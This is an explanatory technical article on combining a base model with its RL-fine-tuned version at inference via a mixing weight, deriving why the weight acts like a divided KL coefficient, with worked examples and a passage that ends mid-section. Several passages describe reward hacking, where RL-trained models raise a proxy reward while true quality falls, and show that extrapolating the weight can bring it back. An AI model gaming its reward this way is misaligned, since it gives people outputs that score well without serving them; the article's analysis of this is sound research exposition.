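# Mixing a base model with its RL-fine-tuned version at inference to control alignment strength

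## The two models and what the mixing weight controls

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning adjusts a generative model, such as one that produces text or images, so that its outputs earn more reward. The reward might be approval from human raters or credit for correct answers to mathematics problems. How far the model moves towards the reward depends on settings that the developers choose before training, and the run produces a single model with that choice built in. Anyone who has kept a copy of the earlier model can adjust this later by combining the two models at inference, when outputs are generated. They can be combined in any proportion without further training, and a number called the mixing weight, w, sets that proportion.

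### Before and after RL

A language model is first trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on turning such models into assistants, compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base gives the name George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the research institute Ai2 trained from Llama 3.1, answers in two sentences and stops.

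Several stages of training separate the base model from the fine-tuned one. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the question-and-answer format from example responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and RL then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check, such as whether the final number is right or whether a program passes its tests.

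Lambert uses "base" for the raw pretrained network. In work on mixing, "base model" or "reference model" more broadly means the model just before RL, which very often has already had supervised fine-tuning. If it has, the difference between the two models is roughly what the model learned from RL. When the base is a raw pretrained network, the difference also includes the habit of answering questions, so moving back towards the base brings back some of the pretrained network's rambling.

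Image generators follow the same pattern. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many small steps, using a network to predict which way to move the noisy image at each step. Flow models work similarly but make a slightly different kind of prediction. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explains that RL suits this process because generation is a sequence of decisions, one per denoising step, and a reward function can score the final result. Stable Diffusion is a typical base model, and an aesthetic score is a typical reward. The same method applies to generative models of proteins and RNA, where the reward might be the molecule's stability.

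### The KL-regularised objective

RL fine-tuning usually balances two aims, to raise the reward and to stay near the base model. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, state the balance in its standard form, which in slightly different notation reads

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

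Here x is a prompt, 𝒟 is the collection of prompts it comes from, and y is a response. The model in training is π, and π(y | x) is the probability it gives to response y after prompt x; π_base is the base model, whose parameters stay frozen. The reward r(x, y) is a single number. The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average, in the first term over prompts and over the responses that π itself generates. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has drifted from another:

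$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

To estimate the KL divergence of the model in training from the base model, one samples responses from the model in training, takes the log of the ratio of its probability for each response to the base model's, and averages the results. The average is zero when the two models agree and large when the model in training puts a lot of probability on text to which the base model assigns very little.

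The KL coefficient β sets how much average reward a change in behaviour must add to justify the divergence it causes. At β = 0.1, a change that adds ten units of divergence improves the objective only if it raises average reward by more than one unit. Uehara and colleagues give the same objective for diffusion models, writing α instead of β. They include the penalty because a model that maximises reward alone may end up too far from the pretrained one.

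When β is too large, the fine-tuned model stays so close to the base that the training achieves little. A β that is too small usually leads to reward hacking, in which the measured reward goes up while the quality it stands for goes down. This can happen because the reward is nearly always a proxy. A reward model trained on human comparisons correlates with what people want only up to a point, and RL tends to produce outputs for which that correlation fails. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that score well without helping anyone, and rare tokens whose repetition raises the score because of a quirk in the reward model. He distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples. A reward-hacking model does improve at what is being measured, but the measure is an imperfect match for what people want.

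The evidence for this goes back to early RLHF experiments, two of which Liu and colleagues recount. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues found that a larger KL divergence came with higher reward but less natural text. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation models at various distances from the base, and human ratings of the summaries first rose, then fell as the models overfitted the reward. Lambert adds a 2022 experiment that needed no human judges for the final comparison. Bai and colleagues split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and ran RL against only one. After roughly 150,000 training samples, gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other.

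The right β depends on the task, the model and the quality of the reward, so no formula gives it in advance. Developers instead pick several values, run the full RL training once for each, and compare the finished models. Liu and colleagues object to the compute this takes, which grows with the size of the model and the range of values to cover. Even if the search succeeds, the chosen model applies the same compromise to every user and prompt.

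### PPO, DPO and GRPO

Three algorithms recur in experiments on mixing, and they treat the KL penalty differently. The descriptions below follow Lambert.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) generates responses, scores them, and raises or lowers each token's probability depending on whether the outcome was better or worse than a learned estimate. A clip limits how far each update moves the model from the version that generated the responses. The clip does not involve the base model, and PPO's objective has no KL term for it, so RLHF implementations subtract a per-token KL penalty from the reward.

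Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model or fresh samples. For each response, it computes the log-ratio of the trained model's probability to the base model's, and training widens the gap between the preferred and rejected log-ratios. The loss multiplies these log-ratios by β and has no separate KL term.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keeps PPO's clipping but drops its learned value estimate. Instead, it samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. Its standard form includes a KL term against the base model in the loss rather than in the reward.

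Many recent reasoning models are trained without the KL term. Lambert gives Magistral, Skywork OR-1 and Open Reasoner Zero as examples, and attributes the change to longer training runs and to verifiable rewards, which are harder to hack than a learned reward model. The base and fine-tuned models can still be mixed just as easily, but it is less clear what a given w corresponds to, because the training had no β for w to rescale.

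### The mixing weight

All forms of mixing share one line of arithmetic:

$$\text{mixture}=(1-w)\cdot\text{base}+w\cdot\text{fine-tuned}=\text{base}+w\cdot(\text{fine-tuned}-\text{base}).$$

The right-hand version starts at the base model and adds w times the change that fine-tuning made. At w = 0 the result is the base model, and at w = 1 it is the fine-tuned model. Values in between interpolate between the two. Above 1, the mixture extrapolates past the fine-tuned model, and the base model's share, 1 − w, becomes negative. Papers also write w as λ or call it the guidance scale.

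A language model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Suppose a user asks for something dubious and the only possible next tokens are "Sure" and "Sorry". The base model gives them logits of 2 and 1, and the fine-tuned model gives them 1 and 3. The probability of "Sorry" is then 27% at w = 0 and 88% at w = 1. At w = 0.5, the mixed logits are 1.5 and 2, so the probability is 62%. At w = 2, they are 0 and 5, and the probability is more than 99%, higher than under either model alone.

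Liu and colleagues show something similar with real models from the Zephyr-7b family, using a prompt that asks how to make a fake credit card. At w = 0 the response lists the steps. At w = 1/6 it expresses disapproval of crime but still gives a general overview, and at w = 1 it strongly advises against the idea. At w = 10 the warning remains, but the text loses coherence and words begin to run together. This is a single illustrative prompt.

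Mixing can happen in three places:

- In next-token logits, as in the example above. Both language models process the same text so far, a weighted sum combines their logits, and the token drawn from the result extends the text for both.
- In denoising predictions. Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, run both image models on the same noisy image at every step and move it along the weighted sum of their predictions.
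- In the models' weights, that is, their parameters (an unlucky clash of vocabulary with the mixing weight). Averaging the parameters produces one new model, which then runs alone. Liu and colleagues found this cheaper than mixing logits but worse in quality.

Jin and colleagues also give an example of why someone would want this control. Their base model was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which was fine-tuned with GRPO to render legible text in images. Fine-tuning raised text accuracy from 54.3% to 88.6% but lowered an automated aesthetic score from 5.40 to 5.20. At w = 0.4, accuracy was 78.5% and the aesthetic score was 5.28, so the mixture kept about 70% of the accuracy gain and 60% of the aesthetic loss. At w = 2.8, accuracy reached 93.0% and the aesthetic score dropped to 5.00. A poster designer and a sign maker might reasonably want different trade-offs, but the fine-tuned model alone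 offers only one. A single automated score is a limited measure of how good an image looks.

### Classifier-free guidance

This arithmetic predates its use with RL. Image generation has relied on it since *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022), which used it to make a diffusion model follow its label or prompt more closely. The existing method, classifier guidance, steered each denoising step with a separate image classifier, which had to be trained on noisy images. Ho and Salimans instead trained one network both with and without the label, by randomly blanking the label during training. At generation, the network runs twice per step, once with the label and once without, and the sampler moves along the difference between the two predictions, past the labelled one.

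Stronger guidance makes samples match the label more closely but reduces their variety. In a toy case with three classes of points in a plane, Ho and Salimans show that it pushes each class away from the others and concentrates most of the class's probability in a smaller region. *Generative Models* (2026) describes the same tradeoff for weights above 1, where the sampler moves away from the unguided prediction.

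Jin and colleagues adapted classifier-free guidance, which combines one network's predictions with and without a prompt. The difference between those predictions reflects what the prompt contributes. RL mixing instead combines predictions from two networks given the same prompt, so the difference reflects what the reward training contributed. Ho and Salimans number the weight differently, with w = 0 as the plain conditional prediction, so their w plus one equals the w in the formula above.

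### Choices in practice

The choice of what to mix depends first on access. Each method needs the logits, denoising predictions or parameters of both models, and commercial services typically return only the finished text or picture. Someone with access to all three must also weigh quality against compute, because mixing logits or denoising predictions requires running both models, while mixing parameters produces a single model to run.

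Choosing w means searching over one number, and testing each value requires generating and evaluating some outputs but no training run. The best w can differ by user or task. Liu and colleagues suggest using the mixture to find promising alignment strengths, then retraining only at those strengths, which leaves a single model to deploy.

Deciding when to stop raising w is harder. In the ideal case, a larger w acts like a smaller β, so extrapolation can bring back the reward hacking that the KL penalty was meant to prevent. The training reward doesn't reliably detect this, because it keeps rising during reward hacking. Detecting it requires another measurement alongside the training reward, such as the score from a reward model not used in training, or a score for a quality that training didn't optimise.

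## Why the mixing weight acts like a KL coefficient

If RL fine-tuning at KL coefficient β reaches the optimum of its objective, mixing the fine-tuned model with its base at weight w gives exactly the model that a new training run at β/w would produce. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, but real training runs only partly meet its assumptions, and the standard form of GRPO violates one of them outright.

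### The best distribution for a given β

Consider a single prompt, so that x can drop out of the notation. This loses nothing, because the objective is an average over prompts and the best responses to one prompt do not depend on the others. For a candidate distribution π over responses, the objective is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}\right].$$

The distribution that maximises it is the tilted distribution, which multiplies the base probability of each response by an exponential of its reward:

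$$\pi^*_\beta(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z_\beta},\qquad Z_\beta=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{base}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}.$$

The normaliser Z_β makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why this is the maximum, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}+\beta\log Z_\beta.$$

Now put the right-hand side in place of r(y) in the objective. The terms in log π_base cancel, which leaves

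$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z_\beta-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta\big).$$

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the tilted distribution is the unique maximiser. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a similar proof. The result also holds for images, where an integral replaces the sum, as long as the normaliser is finite; *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (2026) states this version. A reward with an upper limit guarantees a finite normaliser.

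The formula is much older than language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces its use in control theory to work by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007. Research on fine-tuning language models then largely rediscovered that work.

In the tilted distribution, raising a response's reward by one unit multiplies its odds against another response by e^(1/β). That factor is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. If the base model gives a response zero probability, its probability stays zero at every β.

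### Mixing divides β by w

Adding two models' log-probabilities with weights 1 − w and w amounts to multiplying their probabilities with those weights as exponents. The result is the geometric mixture,

$$m_w(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{1-w}\,\pi_{\text{ft}}(y)^{w},$$

where π_ft is the fine-tuned model and ∝ means "equal up to rescaling". If fine-tuning reached the optimum, the tilted distribution can stand in for π_ft:

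$$m_w(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{1-w}\left(\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\right)^{w}=\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{w\,r(y)/\beta}=\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/(\beta/w)}.$$

The normaliser Z_β, raised to the power w, is the same for every response, so it cancels in the rescaling. The result is the tilted distribution with β/w in place of β, which makes β/w the effective KL coefficient. Liu and colleagues proved this for language models, and Jin and colleagues gave the corresponding derivation for image models. At w = 0 the effective coefficient is infinite, so the mixture is the base model, and at w = 2 it is half the value the developers chose.

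Nobody needs to know the reward function to do this, because the two models already contain it. The quantity

$$\hat r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ft}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}$$

is the implicit reward. If training reached the optimum, it equals the true reward minus a constant, β log Z_β, and a constant has no effect on which responses the model favours.

For the mixing weight to act like a KL coefficient, the exponents have to add up to one. If they add up to α ≠ 1, the base model enters the product as π_base^α, which changes its temperature as well as its tilt. With α above 1, the mixture shifts further towards outputs that are already likely under the base model. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) studies this larger family, in which the exponent on the base model and the strength of the reward are set separately.

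### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with base probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. Fine-tuning at β = 1 multiplies the three probabilities by 1, e and e², then rescales them to sum to 1. The table shows the probabilities that the tilted formula gives at four mixing weights.

| w | β/w | A | B | C | Expected reward | Variance of reward | KL from base |
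|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∞ | 0.6000 | 0.3000 | 0.1000 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.4391 | 0.3620 | 0.1989 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2785 | 0.3785 | 0.3430 | 1.06 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.0725 | 0.2678 | 0.6597 | 1.59 | 0.39 | 1.06 |

The last row should also follow from the rows for w = 0 and w = 1 alone, without the rewards. At w = 2 the exponents are −1 for the base model and 2 for the fine-tuned one, so each response gets its fine-tuned probability squared, divided by its base probability:

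- A: 0.2785² / 0.6 = 0.129
- B: 0.3785² / 0.3 = 0.478
- C: 0.3430² / 0.1 = 1.176

These sum to 1.783, and dividing by that sum gives 0.0725, 0.268 and 0.660, which matches the table. Mixing the probabilities themselves would not work, because A would get a probability of 2 × 0.2785 − 0.6, or about −0.04.

### How reward and divergence grow with w

The log-probability of a response in the ideal mixture changes with w at a rate of (r(y) − E_w[r])/β, where E_w is an average over responses from the mixture. Responses with above-average reward gain probability, the others lose it, and the average itself moves up as w grows. It follows that the mean of any quantity q changes at the rate of its covariance with the reward, an identity that *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) sets out:

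$$\frac{d}{dw}\,\mathbb{E}_w[q]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_w(q,r)}{\beta}.$$

Taking q to be the reward itself turns the covariance into a variance:

$$\frac{d}{dw}\,\mathbb{E}_w[r]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_w(r)}{\beta}.$$

A variance cannot be negative, so expected reward never falls as w rises. It stops rising only when all responses the mixture still produces have the same reward.

The KL divergence from the base model is w·E_w[r]/β minus the logarithm of the normaliser. The normaliser's logarithm grows at the rate E_w[r]/β, which cancels one of the two terms from differentiating the product. That leaves

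$$\frac{d}{dw}\,\mathrm{KL}(m_w\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})=w\,\mathrm{Var}_w\!\left(\frac{r}{\beta}\right).$$

*Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves the same formula in terms of 1/β. Because of the factor w at the front, the first small steps away from the base model add almost no divergence, and later steps add more and more relative to the reward they gain. Dividing the growth rate of divergence by that of expected reward shows that, at weight w, each further unit of expected reward adds w/β units of divergence. In the example, going from w = 0 to w = 1 raises expected reward by 0.56 and divergence by 0.30, while going from w = 1 to w = 2 raises expected reward by 0.52 and divergence by 0.76.

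Near the base model, reward grows in proportion to w and divergence in proportion to w². If the variance changes little as w increases, reward should be linear in the square root of the KL divergence. Bai and colleagues reported this pattern from RLHF runs in 2022, as Liu and colleagues mention. This is decent indirect evidence that real training roughly follows the path of tilted distributions, although other paths could give the same line.

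The covariance formula also shows how extrapolation can raise the reward while lowering quality. Suppose C gets its reward of 2 from a quirk of the reward model, and the true quality of A, B and C is 0, 1 and 0.5. Average quality rises from 0.35 at w = 0 to 0.55 at w = 1 and peaks at 0.60 near w = 1.8, where its covariance with the reward reaches zero. It then falls to 0.56 at w = 3, while expected reward keeps rising.

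### Several rewards

The same substitution works for several fine-tuned models at once. Suppose that K models start from the same base and train at the same β, each on its own reward r_i. Each one contributes a factor of e^(w_i r_i/β), so Liu and colleagues obtain the optimum for the combined reward w_1r_1 + … + w_Kr_K by mixing

$$m(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\,1-\sum_i w_i}\;\prod_{i=1}^{K}\pi_i(y)^{w_i}.$$

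When the weights sum to one, the base model drops out, leaving only the product of the fine-tuned models. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this rule to balance goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The weights can also be negative. The paper gave a weight of 2 to a model tuned for better answers and −1 to one tuned for safer answers. Compared with the first model alone, the harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −11.96, while helpfulness rose from 7.28 to 7.45.

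### If training stopped short

The proof of the β/w identity assumes that training reached the optimum, that the penalty was the KL divergence from the same base model used in the mixture, and that the mixture combines the probabilities of whole outputs. Normalising over whole outputs would require summing over every possible response, so practical methods approximate this mixture by mixing next-token logits or denoising predictions.

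Training always ends somewhat short of the optimum. By the expression for J(π) above, a model whose objective is δ below the maximum has a KL divergence of δ/β from the tilted distribution. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) makes this point in its proofs. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) has a related result, that a model within a given KL budget whose reward is close to the best attainable must also be close to the best model. The same shortfall means a larger divergence when β is small. At β = 0.1, a shortfall of 0.05 means a divergence of 0.5, more than the distance between the base and fine-tuned models in the three-response example.

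Even then, part of the identity holds. Any fine-tuned model that gives some probability to every response the base model can produce is, by definition, the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, so mixing at w gives the exact optimum for that reward at β/w. But the implicit reward may no longer match the one the developers intended.

RL reinforces the responses it samples, and the base model produces B three times as often as C. Suppose training stops early, when the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.30, 0.54 and 0.16. The intended reward still ranks C first, but the implicit reward ranks B first, because B's probability has grown by a factor of 1.8 and C's by only 1.6. At w = 2, the expected intended reward is 1.08 instead of 1.59. As w grows further, the mixture concentrates on B, whose reward is 1, and no value of w makes it concentrate on C.

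If the fine-tuned model makes some response 1.5 times as likely as it should be relative to the others, mixing raises that factor to the power w. Interpolation therefore shrinks training errors, in this case to a factor of 1.22 at w = 0.5, and extrapolation magnifies them, to a factor of 2.25 at w = 2.

Shi and colleagues prove a bound for mixing imperfectly trained models when the mixing weights are positive and sum to one. If no response's log-probability is off by more than L, and the base model's KL divergence from each model is at most C, the mixture's objective is within 2e^C·L of the best possible. The bound is loose for long texts. For example, an error of 0.01 per token over 100 tokens gives L = 1, and with C = 1 the bound is about 5.4.

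Jin and colleagues tested the identity on a problem where they could compute the correct answer. Their base model was a small flow model that generated single numbers from two clusters, with 70% around −2.5 and 30% around 2.5. The reward was 0.1 times the number, and they fine-tuned with a policy gradient at β = 0.3. The formula puts about 70% of the fine-tuned model's samples in the upper cluster, and about 93% of the mixture's samples at w = 2. They report that samples from the mixtures closely matched the theoretical curves at various weights. This confirms the algebra in a setting where training can get close to the optimum, but the setting is much simpler than an image model, whose outputs have many thousands of dimensions and whose reward is far from linear.

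### If the penalty was a different one

The mixing weight acts like a KL coefficient only if the base model is the one that RL penalised divergence from. If RL used a supervised fine-tuned checkpoint for the penalty but the result is mixed with the raw pretrained model, the implicit reward contains an extra term, β times the log-ratio of the supervised checkpoint to the pretrained model. Raising w amplifies this term along with the reward, so the mixture no longer matches training on the original reward with a KL coefficient of β/w.

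KL divergence is also asymmetric. The standard objective uses KL(π‖π_base), which most of this literature calls reverse KL. Forward KL is KL(π_base‖π), which grows without limit if the fine-tuned model abandons anything that the base model produces. The optimum under forward KL, as *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives it, is not exponential in the reward. In the present notation it is

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}{\lambda-r(y)},$$

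where λ is a number larger than every reward, set so that the probabilities sum to one.

Shi and colleagues give a mixing rule for a whole family of penalties, the f-divergences, which average some convex function f of the ratio π/π_base over the base model's responses. With one fine-tuned model, the rule is

$$f'\!\left(\frac{m_w(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}\right)=w\,f'\!\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ft}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}\right)+c,$$

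where f′ is the derivative of f and c is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Reverse KL corresponds to f(u) = u log u. Its derivative is a logarithm plus a constant, so the rule says to mix log-probabilities, as before. Forward KL corresponds to f(u) = −log u, with derivative −1/u, so the quantities to mix are the reciprocals of the ratios.

Using the wrong rule noticeably changes the result. If the three-response model had been trained with forward KL at β = 1, C's probability would be 48%. Retraining at β = 0.5 would raise it to 71%, but the ordinary geometric mixture at w = 2 gives 88%. In experiments with several penalties, Shi and colleagues found that mixing with the rule that matches the penalty generally beat averaging the models' parameters.

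A rule for combining the models exists only if the penalty's function f is a barrier, meaning that its slope becomes infinitely steep as a response's probability approaches zero. This keeps every response's probability positive, so one can work back from it to the reward. Total variation and chi-squared divergence fail this condition, and so does having no penalty. For the case without a penalty, Shi and colleagues give an example with four responses, where two rewards disagree about the first two and one of the other two is a good compromise for both. Each fine-tuned model puts all its probability on the response its reward rates highest. Neither model then shows which of the remaining responses is the good compromise, so no way of combining them can reliably find it.

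### GRPO and training without a KL term

GRPO includes a KL penalty, so it looks like a safe case. For each sampled response, it computes u − log u − 1, where u is the base model's probability divided by the current model's. On average over samples from the current model, this equals the reverse KL divergence, as *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) confirms. Training follows the gradient of the penalty, however, and not its value. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that GRPO differentiates the formula with the samples held fixed, which leaves out the effect of the model's own changes on what it samples. At the point where training settles, the resulting gradient is that of forward KL. (They use the names the other way round and call KL(π_base‖π) the reverse divergence.)

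GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group. Ignoring clipping, Vojnovic and Yun find that a model at which training settles satisfies

$$\pi_{\text{ft}}(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}{1-A(y)/\beta},$$

where A(y) is the normalised advantage of response y over the model's average response. When A/β is small, 1/(1 − A/β) is close to e^(A/β) and the model is nearly a tilted distribution. The two functions part ways as A approaches β. Take a question with one right and one wrong answer, where the base model is right 1% of the time and groups are large. Their formula gives 51% accuracy at β = 1 and 80% at β = 0.5. Mixing the β = 1 model with its base at w = 2 gives 99%, far more than halving β would. At β = 0.04, which they cite as the default in a popular training library, accuracy is above 99.8% for any base probability other than zero.

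Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO would reach the standard optimum if it weighted the penalty by the ratio of new to old probabilities and stopped dividing by the standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) analyses GRPO with only the penalty corrected, assuming rewards of 0 or 1, an exact reverse KL penalty and no clipping. Each round of training then ends at a tilted distribution, with a tilt strength of roughly 1/(β√(p(1 − p))), where p is the success rate on that prompt in the previous round. The tilt therefore varies between prompts, and changing β also changes p. For a prompt that the base model solves half the time, repeated rounds at β = 4 settle at a success rate of 63%. Mixing at w = 2 raises this to 74%, and retraining at β = 2 gives 76%. Predicting the result from β/w is off by only two points here, so the larger error in the previous example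 depends heavily on the form of the penalty.

Without a KL term, the optimum puts all probability on the highest-reward responses. If several tie, as correct answers do under a 0/1 reward, any split between them is equally good. The trained model depends on where training started and when it stopped. Mixing still multiplies the implicit reward by w, for any choice of β, but the result is only analogous to a model trained at β/w.

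Image models often fall into this group. Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* that a diffusion model's probability for a finished image is intractable, so developers either drop the KL term or penalise divergence over the entire denoising path. This path penalty is an upper bound on the KL term in the objective, and reaching its optimum generally requires tilting the initial noise distribution too, which ordinary samplers don't do.

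The identity can also hold for a method with no explicit KL term. Anil and colleagues show that fine-tuning on the best of N samples from the base model optimises the KL-regularised objective for a reshaped reward. That reward divided by the KL coefficient is (N − 1) log F, where F is the fraction of base samples that score lower. If rewards have no ties and the fine-tuned model exactly matches the distribution of the selected samples, mixing at weight w multiplies N − 1 by w. A model trained on the best of four samples and mixed at w = 2 then has the same distribution as the best of seven.

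## Mixing next-token predictions in a language model

Liu and colleagues approximate the geometric mixture of whole responses by mixing the two models' predictions one token at a time. They call this decoding-time realignment (DeRa). The approximation tends to get worse as w rises above 1.

### The DeRa procedure

DeRa needs the base model, the fine-tuned model, a prompt and a value of w. It starts with an empty response and repeats four steps:

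1. Run both models on the prompt and the response so far. For every token v in the vocabulary, the base model returns a logit b_v and the fine-tuned model a logit f_v.
2. Compute the mixed logit (1 − w)b_v + w f_v for every token.
3. Apply the softmax function to turn the mixed logits into probabilities.
4. Draw a token from these probabilities and add it to the response.

The loop ends when it draws the end-of-response token. Both models work on the same response, so each has to continue text that it might never have produced on its own. Because w appears only in step 2, an operator can change it between users, prompts or turns of a conversation without modifying either model.

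Mixing the logits gives a geometric mixture of the two next-token distributions. The softmax function defines the two models' probabilities as

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(v)=\frac{e^{b_v}}{\sum_u e^{b_u}},\qquad \pi_{\text{ft}}(v)=\frac{e^{f_v}}{\sum_u e^{f_u}}.$$

Raising them to the powers 1 − w and w and multiplying gives

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(v)^{1-w}\,\pi_{\text{ft}}(v)^{w}=\frac{e^{(1-w)b_v+w f_v}}{\left(\sum_u e^{b_u}\right)^{1-w}\left(\sum_u e^{f_u}\right)^{w}}.$$

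The denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, leaving the softmax of the mixed logits.

### The missing factor

DeRa rescales at every token, whereas the whole-response mixture rescales only once, over complete responses. To compare them, let s be the prompt and the response so far, v a candidate for the next token, and c everything that might come after v. In the whole-response mixture, the weight of v is a sum over all possible continuations c. The terms for v itself come out of the sum, which leaves

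$$m_w(v\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid s)^{1-w}\,\pi_{\text{ft}}(v\mid s)^{w}\;\phi_w(s,v),$$

$$\phi_w(s,v)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid s,v)}\left[\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ft}}(c\mid s,v)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(c\mid s,v)}\right)^{w}\right].$$

DeRa uses the same formula without φ_w. This factor is the two models' probability ratio raised to the power w, averaged over continuations drawn from the base model. Computing it exactly would require summing over all continuations, which DeRa was designed to avoid.

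At w = 0 every ratio becomes 1, so their average φ_w is also 1. At w = 1 the base probabilities cancel, leaving the sum of the fine-tuned model's probabilities, which is again 1. φ_w is at most 1 between these two weights and at least 1 beyond w = 1, where it keeps growing with w unless the two models agree on every continuation. The logarithm of φ_w is w − 1 times the Rényi divergence of order w, a generalization of the KL divergence, between the two models' distributions over continuations.

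If φ_w is the same for all candidate tokens, it cancels and DeRa is exact. This happens when the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single token, because nothing follows it. Otherwise, under extrapolation, the exact rule gives more probability than DeRa does to the tokens after which the two models differ most.

The factor can also be described in terms of reward. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) derives the exact way to sample a tilted distribution token by token, which is to add to each base logit the logarithm of the average of e^(r/β) over the base model's continuations. For a model retrained at β/w, this correction would be log 𝔼[e^(wr/β)]. DeRa instead multiplies the original correction by w, which gives w log 𝔼[e^(r/β)]. The two results differ unless all continuations of a token earn the same reward.

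### A two-token example

Suppose the first token of a response is A or B, each with probability 0.5 under the base model. B ends the response. A is followed by G or H, again with probability 0.5 each. The value of e^(r/β) is 3 for AG, 1 for AH and 2 for B.

The average of e^(r/β) after A is (3 + 1)/2 = 2, the same as after B. Optimal fine-tuning therefore leaves the first-token probabilities of A and B at 0.5 each and only changes what follows A, raising the probability of G to 0.75. Since both models give A a probability of 0.5, DeRa does too at every w.

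Retraining at half the KL coefficient squares the values of e^(r/β). The average after A becomes (9 + 1)/2 = 5 and the average after B becomes 4, so the exact probability of A is 5/9, or 0.56. At w = 5, the averages are 122 and 32, and the probability of A is 0.79.

| w | φ_w after A | P(A), exact | P(A), DeRa | P(AG), exact | P(AG), DeRa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
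| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 3.81 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

As w grows without limit, the exact mixture puts all its probability on AG, the response with the highest reward, while DeRa keeps half of its probability on B. The error is small for interpolation, at less than one percentage point when w = 0.5. Real responses run to hundreds of tokens, though, and φ_w can vary much more between candidates than it does in this example.

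The same gap separates two ways of sharpening a single model. Low-temperature sampling raises each next-token probability to a power above 1 and rescales at every step, while the "power distribution" raises the probability of the whole text to that power and rescales once. Sharpening is the special case of mixing in which the base model gives every text of a fixed length the same probability. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that the two methods differ: compared with low-temperature sampling, the power distribution favours tokens with a few very likely continuations over tokens with many unlikely ones. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) constructs a two-token case in which the two methods give different first tokens the higher probability. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) proves that the power distribution equals the low-temperature one times a factor, the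 counterpart of φ_w, for each token's expected future.

### Measuring and correcting the error

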